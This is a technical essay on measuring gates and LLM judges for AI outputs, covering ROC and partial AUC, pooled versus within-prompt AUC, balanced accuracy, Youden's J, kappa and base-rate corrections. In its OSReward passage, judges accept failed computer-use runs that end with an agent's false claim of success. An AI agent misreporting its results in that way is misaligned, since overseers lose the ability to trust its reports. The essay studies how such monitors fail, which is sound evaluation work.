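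| Good outputs passed at 1% FPR | 60.4% | 2.5% |

If both gates score the 10,000 outputs from before, of which 1,000 are good, an expert who wants 95% of the good ones has to read 8,825 outputs with gate A and 4,370 with gate B. B is much better for the expert, but it is nearly useless for someone who is collecting training data and can tolerate an FPR of at most 1%. At that FPR, each gate accepts 90 bad outputs, but A accepts 604 good ones and B accepts 25.

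These two shapes are extreme, but the ten data sets described earlier showed that curves often cross. One reason, according to Hand, is that people mostly compare similar classifiers, often successive versions of the same one with small changes. When two curves are similar, one is unlikely to lie above the other everywhere. A classifier can even have the larger AUC and be worse at almost every threshold anyone would use.

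### What resampling needs from the curve

Resampling, which draws answers until one passes the gate, shows how much the shape of the ROC curve matters. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives its accuracy on a single prompt from the ROC curve for that prompt's answers and π, the policy's chance of getting that prompt right. The accuracy of the final answer equals the gate's precision, and the average number of draws is one divided by the share of answers that pass.

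With a very strict threshold, the gate works near the origin of the curve. If the curve leaves the origin with slope $s$, then TPR is about $s$ times FPR there. Putting this into the formula for precision makes FPR cancel, which leaves

$$\text{accuracy limit} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

More sampling can't get past this limit unless the curve starts above zero, as A's does. In that case, some good answers outscore every bad one, so a strict enough threshold gives 100% accuracy with a finite number of samples.

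With a very loose threshold, the other end of the curve matters. If the slope at the top right corner is $t$, accuracy at first rises with each extra draw at a rate of

$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi)(1-t)}{1-\pi+\pi t}$$

A flat end ($t = 0$) gives the fastest start, at a rate of π. Best-of-N sampling instead depends on the whole curve. For N = 2, the gain over a single draw is exactly π(1 − π)(2 × AUC − 1), so AUC is the right metric for picking the higher-scoring of two answers.

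The next table applies these results to a prompt that the policy gets right 10% of the time.

| Draws per answer | A, draw until one passes | B, draw until one passes | A, best-of-N | B, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15.7% | 20.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 21.7% | 25.2% | 19.9% |
| 16 | 96.2% | 21.7% | 64.4% | 21.7% |

At an average of two draws, B looks like the better gate for resampling. But B has nearly reached its limit of 21.7%, and A overtakes it at about three draws. (For the draw-until-pass columns, the number of draws is an average that the threshold sets.)

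Dorner and colleagues prove that nobody can predict this from results with few draws. Knowing a scorer's resampling accuracy for every number of draws up to some maximum determines only the right-hand part of the ROC curve. The left-hand part could have almost any shape, so accuracy could approach 0 or 100% as draws increase. Assuming that the curve gets steadily flatter rules out a decline, but if accuracy is still rising at the maximum number of draws, it could level off there or continue to 100%. They prove a similar result for best-of-N.

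They tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH500, a set of harder ones. Small Qwen3 and Llama models wrote the answers, and models from the same families scored them from 0 to 10. For each of a few questions, they drew and scored 1,000 answers, estimated each scorer's ROC curve, and predicted the accuracy of both sampling methods. They then simulated the sampling with the same 1,000 answers they had used to estimate the curves, so the close fit between predicted and simulated accuracy mainly confirms the algebra.

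The runs on the full test sets are more informative, since the theorems cover only single prompts. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B scored them. On GSM8K, the two scorers gave the same accuracy with few draws, but accuracy differed noticeably with more. A pilot with few draws would have given no reason to use the larger scorer. On both test sets, drawing answers until one passed was better than best-of-N for the same average compute, but the difference disappeared as the number of draws grew.

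### A scorer that only recognizes easy prompts

The last few paragraphs were about the ROC curve for one prompt. Teams usually pool the outputs for all prompts and compute a single AUC, which can be very different from the AUC for one prompt.

Suppose half of a policy's outputs answer an easy prompt, where 90% are good, and half answer a hard prompt, where 10% are good. The scorer gives 1 to every answer to the easy prompt and 0 to every answer to the hard one, so its score depends only on the prompt. If we draw a good output and a bad one at random, the probability that the good one comes from the easy prompt and the bad one from the hard prompt is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the scorer ranks these pairs correctly. With probability 0.18, both come from the same prompt and tie, which counts as half. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, even though the AUC within each prompt is 0.50.

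This gate cannot tell a good answer from a bad one to the same prompt, yet with the threshold between 0 and 1 it has an excellent TPR of 0.9, FPR of 0.1 and precision of 0.9. In resampling, it would accept the first answer to the easy prompt and never accept one to the hard prompt. As a filter for training data, it would discard every good answer to the hard prompt, and those may be the most useful examples in the set.

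*It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a study of the reasoning that language models write out, puts the general relation in one line, where λ is the share of good-bad pairs that come from the same prompt:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

λ is 0.18 in the example but much smaller in real test sets. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that predict whether an AI agent's current attempt at a task will fail. (It counts failures as positive, which doesn't change AUC as long as high scores also mean failure.) One of its data sets has 500 tasks with ten attempts each. A failed attempt can be compared with at most nine successful attempts at the same task and far more at other tasks, so only about 0.07% of the pairs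 compare attempts at the same task, and the within-task AUC has practically no influence on the pooled AUC.

They then scored attempts by task difficulty alone. This gave a pooled AUC of up to 0.945, but a within-task AUC of exactly 0.500, because every attempt at the same task got the same score. AUCs reported for published monitors are often between 0.85 and 0.94. The monitors they tested had within-task AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.55 early in an attempt, although the signal got stronger later. Stopping bad attempts early became worthwhile only when within-task AUC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

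*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a different kind of score, a model's certainty about the words it is writing. In all 20 combinations of five models and four measures of certainty, certainty was better at telling which questions the model tends to get right than at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

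Pooling across other kinds of groups causes the same problem. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced an AUC of 0.806, even though this can't distinguish between tasks within a benchmark. Giving every task in every benchmark the same difficulty still produced 0.715, presumably because the predictions also accounted for which model was answering. A golden set that mixes outputs from strong and weak policies could inflate a gate's AUC in the same way. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026), which tests confidence scores on several kinds of question, reports pooled AUC for completeness but not as a headline figure.

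Computing AUC for each prompt and then averaging fixes this. Zhou and colleagues give equal weight to every question that has both right and wrong answers. *LPDS* (2026), a study of how robustly models answer variations of a question, weights each group of variations by its number of pairs. This gives groups with many examples of both classes more influence and makes the average less noisy. Either way, the golden set needs several outputs per prompt. With only one, λ is zero and the within-prompt AUC can't be measured. As *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out, the only option then is to check whether the scorer adds anything to a baseline that uses only the prompt.

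Pooled AUC can also understate how well a scorer suits its task. The earlier scorer that ranked the answers to each prompt perfectly would be ideal for best-of-N, yet its pooled AUC was 0.75. A team that plans to use one threshold for all prompts therefore needs both the pooled and the per-prompt AUC.

Recognizing easy prompts is still useful for some purposes. An expert who reads one output per prompt can find good ones faster by starting with the easy prompts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, under a fixed budget, deciding which tasks should get more computation worked better than only stopping attempts that looked bad. Zhou and colleagues used certainty at the start of an answer to decide how many answers to draw, and certainty near the end to weight the votes among them. Compared with a majority vote over 256 answers, their method raised accuracy slightly, from 78.71% to 79.54%,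 and generated 82.4% less text.

### Which costs does AUC assume?

Hand's main criticism of AUC is more fundamental than the problem of crossing curves: AUC rates scorers with different scores under different assumptions about how harmful each type of error is. The best threshold depends on the ratio of the harm from a false positive to the harm from a false negative, so one could rate a scorer by the harm its errors cause at the best threshold, averaged over the plausible ratios. Hand shows that AUC amounts to such an average, but the scorer's own scores determine how much weight each ratio gets, even though the harm from an error doesn't depend on which scorer made it. Hand compares this weighting to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

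Gates A and B are a clear example. At a base rate of 10%, A's AUC puts 94% of its weight on the case where losing a good output is 22.5 times as bad as passing a bad one, and the other 6% on the case where losing a good output costs nothing. B's AUC puts 46% of its weight on a ratio of 3.6 and the other 54% on the case where passing a bad output costs nothing. The two averages are equal but have no cost ratio in common. (Each straight piece of a curve gets a weight equal to the share of outputs that lie on it. The cost ratio is the one for which the earlier slope rule gives that piece's slope, here 9 divided by the slope.)

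Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses one fixed set of weights for every classifier. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from assuming that people always use the best threshold. They consider someone who picks an output at random and uses its score as the threshold. If every balance between the two kinds of error (base rate and costs combined) is equally likely, the expected loss is

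$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1-\text{AUC}}{2}$$

which treats all scorers alike. They also note that Hand's criticism doesn't affect AUC as a measure of ranking.

The reply does make AUC coherent, but choosing a threshold at random is a strange way to run a gate. Even a perfect scorer has a loss of 1/4 under this rule, because a random threshold usually misclassifies some examples even when the ranking is perfect. Flach and colleagues are right that the best threshold on test data may not be the best one later. Still, a team that chooses its threshold deliberately and roughly knows its costs is closer to Hand's case. It can do better than either AUC or H by averaging expected cost over its own range of cost ratios.

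### Measuring only part of the curve

A simpler fix is *partial AUC*, which measures the area under only the part of the curve that the gate might use. Hand traces the idea to work by McClish in 1989 and by Dodd and Pepe in 2003. If the FPR must stay below 10%, we average TPR over that range. Gate A then scores 0.62 and gate B scores 0.125, so they no longer tie. If recall must be at least 90%, we can instead average FPR over recalls from 90% to 100%. B is now better, because it passes 38% of the bad outputs on average while A passes 87.5%. A more recent version, the lower-left partial AUC, limits both FPR and TPR.

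Partial AUC lacks the objectivity that Hand lists among AUC's merits, since someone has to choose the range. It also uses less of the data. With 100 bad outputs in the golden set, the part of the curve below an FPR of 1% depends only on where the highest-scoring bad output falls.

### Precision-recall area and rare classes

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the rarity of good outputs is no reason to replace AUC (also called AUROC) with the area under the *precision-recall curve* (AUPRC), contrary to the usual advice. That curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. In the paper's analysis, the two metrics differ in how much they reward improvements at the top of the ranking, and rarity doesn't favor either one.

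The nine outputs from the start of this section show how AUC and precision-recall area differ. A bad output sits directly above a good one at positions 3 and 4, and again at positions 6 and 7. Swapping either pair raises AUC from 0.80 to 0.85, because it puts one more of the 20 good-bad pairs in the right order. The usual estimate of precision-recall area averages the precision at each good output, which gives 0.83. Swapping the higher pair raises this to 0.89, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.85. McDermott and colleagues prove in general that correcting a neighboring pair adds the same amount to AUC wherever the pair is, but adds more to precision-recall area the higher the pair is ranked.

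They therefore recommend precision-recall area when false positives are the worse error, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for costly trials, and AUC when missed positives are worse. The results for gates A and B support this recommendation. At a base rate of 10%, A has a precision-recall area of 0.69 and B has 0.22. With balanced classes the figures are 0.86 and 0.71, so A scores higher even when neither class is rare. Suppose a team follows the usual advice and uses precision-recall area because good outputs are rare. If it then gives the passed outputs to an expert who needs 95% of the good ones, it will have chosen A, which gives the expert more than twice as much to read as B.

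Precision-recall area can also favor groups in which positives are common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positives, and repeatedly chose whichever small random change to the ranking most improved the metric. Choosing by precision-recall area improved the ranking in the 5% group but worsened it in the 1% group, while choosing by AUC improved both. On four real data sets the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives. For a gate, the groups might be easy and hard prompts, and selecting scorers by precision-recall area could then bring improvements mostly on the easy ones.

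McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers to find out how the advice spread, and found 424 that repeated it. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation was a paper that recommends looking at precision-recall *curves* when classes are unbalanced but never says that the area under them is the better metric.

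One argument for the usual advice still holds for gates, which is that AUC can look misleadingly high when positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues answer that a metric's value doesn't matter for comparing models, only whether it rewards the right improvements. That is a good answer when choosing between two scorers. But a pass mark depends on the value itself, and an AUC of 0.80 may sound good enough. Gate B has that AUC, yet at a base rate of 10%, no threshold gives it a precision above 22%.

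## When is balanced accuracy the right single number?

AUC covers every threshold a scorer could have, but a gate runs at only one. *Balanced accuracy* measures the gate at that threshold by averaging its success rates on the two classes:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1-\text{FPR})}{2}$$

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the gate's accuracy on acceptable outputs and its accuracy on unacceptable ones, so it equals the raw accuracy the gate would have if half the outputs were acceptable.

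*Youden's J*, which is TPR − FPR, carries the same information on another scale, since J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, wanted an objective way to rate imperfect medical tests. A test that ignores the patient has a J of 0, and a perfect test has a J of 1. On the ROC plot, J is the height of the operating point above the diagonal. (The sign of J also matters when verdicts train the policy: if the errors are random, it decides whether the policy learns in the right direction.)

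| Gate | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | J | Accuracy at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.825 | 0.65 | 72.5% |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.735 | 0.47 | 92.3% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Passes everything | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 10.0% |

A pass mark of 0.6 on balanced accuracy accepts both real gates and rejects both empty ones, which no pass mark on raw accuracy can do here.

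### Comparing models with an imperfect judge

Collot and colleagues make the most detailed case for balanced accuracy. They focus on estimating how often a model's answers show a behavior, such as breaking a safety policy. They count violations as positive, so TPR is the share of violations the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers it flags.

Suppose a share $x$ of a model's answers really are violations. The judge reports the share

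$$y = \text{TPR}\cdot x + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-x) = \text{FPR} + J\cdot x$$

If a second model's true share differs by $\Delta x$, the FPR term cancels in the comparison, and the reported difference is

$$\Delta y = J\cdot\Delta x$$

When a judge has a J of 0.5, the measured difference between any two models is half the true difference. When J is 0, the measured share is the same for every model. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the judge with the highest J, but reporting it as balanced accuracy because people find a scale from 0 to 1 easier to read.

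Here is the earlier judge, which flagged 63 of 83 violations, next to a more cautious one tested on the same 1,000 examples.

| | High-recall judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Harmless answers flagged, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Recall on violations | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The high-recall judge catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation. Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed violation equally, so it falls. Balanced accuracy rises, because the set has 11 harmless answers for each violation and the metric therefore weights a missed violation as heavily as 11 false alarms.

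### A higher J can come with more noise

The equation for $\Delta y$ is correct, but it describes the judge's average behavior. With a limited number of answers, the reported shares fluctuate, usually less for a judge that flags few answers.

This changes which judge is better in Collot and colleagues' second case, where 20% of the examples are violations. The first judge catches 25% of the violations and flags 2.5% of the harmless answers, for a J of 0.225. The second catches 20% and raises no false alarms, for a J of 0.20. They call the first judge better because its J is higher. But if someone uses these judges to compare a model that violates the policy 15% of the time with one that violates it 25% of the time, it takes about 1,030 answers from each model for the reported difference to reach two standard errors with the first judge, and about 770 with the second. In the case with 83 violations,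 the same calculation gives nearly equal results for the two judges.

So even for comparing models, the judge with the highest J is clearly the best choice only when there are enough answers that noise hardly matters, or when its J is much higher than the other judges'.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios. Each had five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges whose TPR and FPR were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best judge in a scenario was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They checked how often each metric, measured on a golden set, would have picked that judge.

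| Metric used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

When violations made up less than 5% of the golden set, the loss for accuracy was more than double its value on balanced sets, while the loss for balanced accuracy was only slightly higher than on balanced sets.

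I would trust the ordering in this table more than the size of the gaps. Uniform draws make half of all the simulated judges worse than chance, meaning that they flag harmless answers more often than violations. Real judges are rarely that bad, and anyone with a golden set would notice. The simulation also gives each judge the same error rates on all five models. (The paper is inconsistent about the sample sizes: the main text gives 200 answers per model and 800 golden labels, and the appendix gives 2,000 of each.)

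### F1, kappa and the Matthews correlation

*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It doesn't include true negatives, and its value depends on which class is called positive. Macro-F1 removes this asymmetry by averaging the F1 scores of the two classes, but it still depends on the base rate.

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

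Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement between the judge and the labels, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge gave its verdicts at random, at its usual rates. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and labels, with both coded as 0 or 1. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) prefer it to balanced accuracy in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*.

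The next table applies all four to the lenient and strict gates, with acceptable outputs as positive.

| Metric | Lenient, 10% base rate | Strict, 10% base rate | Lenient, 50% base rate | Strict, 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.825 | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.735 |
| F1 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Kappa | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

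Only balanced accuracy ranks the gates the same way in both halves of the table. The other three metrics rank the strict gate higher at 10% and the lenient gate higher at 50%, as raw accuracy did. In the case with 83 violations, the cautious judge also scores higher on F1 (0.47 against 0.45) and kappa (0.42 against 0.38).

Evaluators disagree about whether to use kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses it as the main measure of LLM judges because raw agreement includes agreement by chance. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and *AdversaBench* (2026) warns that kappa falls sharply when one label dominates, even if the judges broadly agree on the hard cases. Collot and colleagues object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, which is irrelevant when the true labels are known.

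A judge that correctly classifies 95% of each class has a J of 0.90 at any base rate, but its kappa falls from 0.90 when the classes are balanced to 0.26 when 1% of the outputs are positive. At that 1% base rate, only 16% of the judge's positive verdicts are right, so the low kappa is a fair warning to anyone who acts on single verdicts. However, it badly understates how well the judge separates the classes.

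The Matthews correlation has a use that its critics and supporters could probably agree on. It equals

$$J\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{y(1-y)}}$$

and the term $y(1-y)$ is the noise in the judge's reported share. If a team wants to detect small differences between models with similar violation rates, the judge with the highest Matthews correlation at that rate needs the fewest answers. The team should calculate it from TPR, FPR and the real rate, since a golden set often has a different mix.

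### LLM judges tend to approve

A metric that weights the classes equally is particularly useful for LLM judges, because many of them accept too much. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of model-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

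This is hard to see in raw accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. At that mix, a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback would be 90.7% accurate. Its balanced accuracy would be about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 of a judge that approves everything, which would be 92.5% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) and accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). At the same mix, its accuracy would be lower than the first judge's, at 81.5%, but its balanced accuracy would be higher, at 0.69.

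Polling more judges didn't remove the bias. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better with a veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges object. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

Newer judges show the same tendency. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers, 43% of them successful. Wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes three to one. If the two error rates were equal, the ratio would be only about 1.3 to one, because failed runs were more common. The judges relied more on the agent's written account than on the screenshots, so they often accepted failed runs that ended with a claim of success.

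On a harder subset where 30% of the runs succeeded, the most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 69.7%, about the same as a judge that always answers "fail". Claude's balanced accuracy was 0.70, while the always-fail judge's is 0.50. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly every run in this subset and rejected only 1.5% of the failed ones, so its balanced accuracy was also 0.50.

Other tests also suggest that judges accept bad outputs more readily than they reject good ones. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of chart-drawing code, one judge accepted 98.1% of the good outputs but rejected only 9.4% of the bad ones. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that its three best judges made 60% to 65% of their mistakes by accepting wrong answers, though that share also depends on how many answers were wrong.

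Not all judges have this tendency. Sun and colleagues found a smaller group of strict judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the checkers used for training, cites a math reward model that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easy to spot. A team has to measure whether its own judge is too strict or too lenient.

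### Correcting the rate that a judge reports

An approving judge makes most policies look better than they are. At a base rate of 10%, the lenient gate passes 36.5% of the outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the reported share is too high whenever the true share is below

$$\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR}+(1-\text{TPR})}$$

and too low whenever it is above. For the lenient gate, the two agree at 86%. A policy with fewer acceptable outputs than that gets a flattering report.

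Since the equation for $y$ has only one unknown once a golden set has supplied TPR and FPR, we can solve it for the true share:

$$x = \frac{y-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For the lenient gate, (0.365 − 0.30) / 0.65 recovers the base rate of 0.10. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It works even if the golden set and the real stream have different base rates, provided TPR and FPR are the same in both.

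One can also choose the threshold so that the gate passes the same share of the golden set as is truly acceptable. False positives and false negatives are then equal in number, so they cancel in the pass rate. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* recommends this for studies that estimate how common impairment is. But the errors cancel only at that base rate, so the method is a poor way to track an improving policy, whose base rate changes.

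The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies every error in the measured rates. Suppose a gate has a TPR of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.30. At a base rate of 10%, it passes 31% of the outputs. If the FPR measured on the golden set is 0.33, the corrected share is (0.31 − 0.33) / 0.07, or −29%, which is impossible. The same error of 0.03 with the lenient gate turns 10% into 5.6%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that when J = 0, the reported share is the same whatever the true share is, so no correction can recover the true share from it.

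*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deployed gate in this state. It checked 100 conversations with a food-ordering agent and flagged none, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The correction becomes zero divided by zero. The gate failed mostly because of bad engineering. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the underlying LLM judge had noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores.

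Even a good correction may not be better than using the same human labels to estimate the rate directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches and, on data from Chatbot Arena, found no judge that was clearly accurate enough to make the corrected estimate less noisy.

### When the judge's errors depend on the model

Both the argument for J and the correction assume that a judge has the same error rates on every model. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that judges may favor answers from related models.

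Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly the assumption can fail. Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models widened the estimated gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49.

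Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but produced an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. A method called PPI++, which starts from human labels on each model's own answers and gives a poor judge's verdicts little weight, got the direction right but overestimated the lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. This makes sense for a gate too, since a new version of the policy is in effect another model.

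### What equal weights assume about a gate

A gate usually has another job, which is to decide what to do with each output. For that job, weighting the two classes equally assumes something about how bad each kind of error is. Youden wrote that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives", but *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is true only when the classes are equally common.

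The reason follows from the earlier slope rule. J is highest where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, because beyond that point loosening the threshold adds more to FPR than to TPR. Setting the target slope to 1 gives

$$\frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

At a base rate of 10%, choosing by balanced accuracy therefore means counting rejecting a good output as nine times as bad as passing a bad one. The lenient gate is better than the strict one whenever that ratio is above 5.4, so it has the higher balanced accuracy. A ratio of nine may be about right for an expert searching for rare proofs, but it is probably far too high for someone filtering millions of training examples, for whom the strict gate is the better choice despite its lower balanced accuracy.

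The implied ratio also changes with the policy. If the policy improves until half its outputs are good, the ratio falls to 1, and at 90% it is one ninth, even though the harm from an error may not have changed. Smits makes the same point about lung cancer. Choosing by J would treat a missed case as worse in women than in men only because the disease is rarer among women, and an oncologist is unlikely to agree.

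Smits doesn't reject J altogether. When a disease is rare and a positive result only sends the patient to a doctor, missing a case is much worse than a false alarm, so it makes sense that J implies a higher cost for misses. The same is true of a gate that looks for rare good outputs and sends them to a human reviewer. Balanced accuracy is a reasonable single number there, or wherever the team's own cost ratio is close to $(1-\pi)/\pi$. If the ratio is very different, expected cost is the better test.

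Collot and colleagues themselves warn that safety teams may need very high recall on violations, and that the separate error rates still need checking. Real judges with similar balanced accuracies can suit different jobs, as gates A and B did. On the harder computer-use recordings, Claude Opus 4.8 has a balanced accuracy of 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 0.68, but Opus accepts 70% of the successful runs and 30% of the failed ones, while Sonnet accepts 91% of the successful runs and 55% of the failed ones.

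## What precision and recall should be required at the working threshold?

People who use a gate mostly notice what share of the outputs that pass are good (precision) and what share of the good outputs pass (recall). Balanced accuracy gives neither number. Precision and recall both change with the threshold, so a team should measure them at the threshold the gate will use.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows how much precision and recall can change with the threshold. It runs six methods of judging whether an AI agent completed a task on a phone and uses the number of "success" votes as the score. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, requiring three votes gives 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five raises precision to 95.1% but lowers recall to 67.4%. The paper considers three votes suitable for evaluating agents and five closer to what reward modeling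 needs. It also asked the judges for their confidence, but they reported high confidence in at least 95% of their verdicts, which leaves almost no room to move a threshold.

An accuracy figure can hide a poor operating point. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses an LLM judge to pick out paraphrases for training safety filters. The judge is 81.65% accurate, but its precision is 64.12% and its recall 57.10%, so more than a third of the pairs it passes aren't paraphrases. Those figures imply that about a quarter of the test pairs were paraphrases, which means that rejecting every pair would have been about 75% accurate. Passing only the verdicts with a probability of at least 0.98 raises precision to 91.67% but cuts recall to 6.51%. (The percentages fit 22 correct pairs out of 24 passed, so even the high precision is a rough estimate.)

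### Precision at the real base rate

The chance that a random output is acceptable and passes is π·TPR, and the chance that it is unacceptable and passes is (1 − π)·FPR. The earlier formula for precision divides π·TPR by the sum of the two. Dividing it by (1 − π)·FPR alone gives a version that is easier to use:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

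The first factor on the right is the number of good outputs per bad one before the gate, and the gate multiplies it by TPR/FPR. In the earlier example, TPR/FPR is 3.2 at the lenient threshold and 16.7 at the strict one.

| Base rate | Precision, lenient | Precision, strict |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.94 |

Polling more judges helps when it raises the multiplier, TPR/FPR. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared one call to a randomly chosen LLM judge with a majority vote of nine calls. On MATH-500, the vote accepted slightly more of the correct answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more of the wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%). TPR/FPR fell from 1.84 to 1.79, and the extra calls brought almost no benefit. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, so more calls mostly repeated the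 mistake. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, and the final answers improved.

A golden set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs overstates precision when good outputs are rare in practice. If a team tests the lenient threshold on 500 good and 500 bad outputs, 475 good ones and 150 bad ones pass, for a precision of 0.76. On the real stream, where 10% of outputs are good, the same threshold has a precision of 0.26.

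The fix is to weight each golden output by its class's share of the real stream divided by its class's share of the golden set. Each good output then counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each bad one as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The 475 accepted good outputs count as 95 and the 150 accepted bad ones as 270, so precision is 95/(95 + 270), or about 0.26. Putting the measured TPR and FPR into the formula gives the same answer.

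The team needs an estimate of the real base rate, for example from labelling a random sample of the stream. If it knows only that the base rate is between 5% and 15%, precision at the lenient threshold could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.36. If a gate is already in use, the team can estimate its precision without knowing the base rate, by labelling a sample of the outputs that passed. But that sample can't be used to estimate recall, which also depends on how many good outputs the gate rejected. Those are hard to find, since they make up only 50 of the 6,350 outputs rejected at the lenient threshold.

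Re-weighting also assumes that TPR and FPR are the same on the golden set and on the real stream. This fails if the golden set's bad outputs are unusually obvious, and it can fail when the policy changes. Iyengar tested programs by 17 models, using a benchmark's original unit tests as the gate and a more thorough set of tests as the truth. The gate passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found on the same benchmark that passing programs were more often wrong if a weaker model had written them. These results are compatible because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes fewer of them. Precision therefore tends to rise as a policy improves, though probably by less than the table suggests.

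### Turning a precision target into a limit on false positives

If precision must be at least $P$, rearranging the formula gives

$$\text{FPR} \le \text{TPR}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

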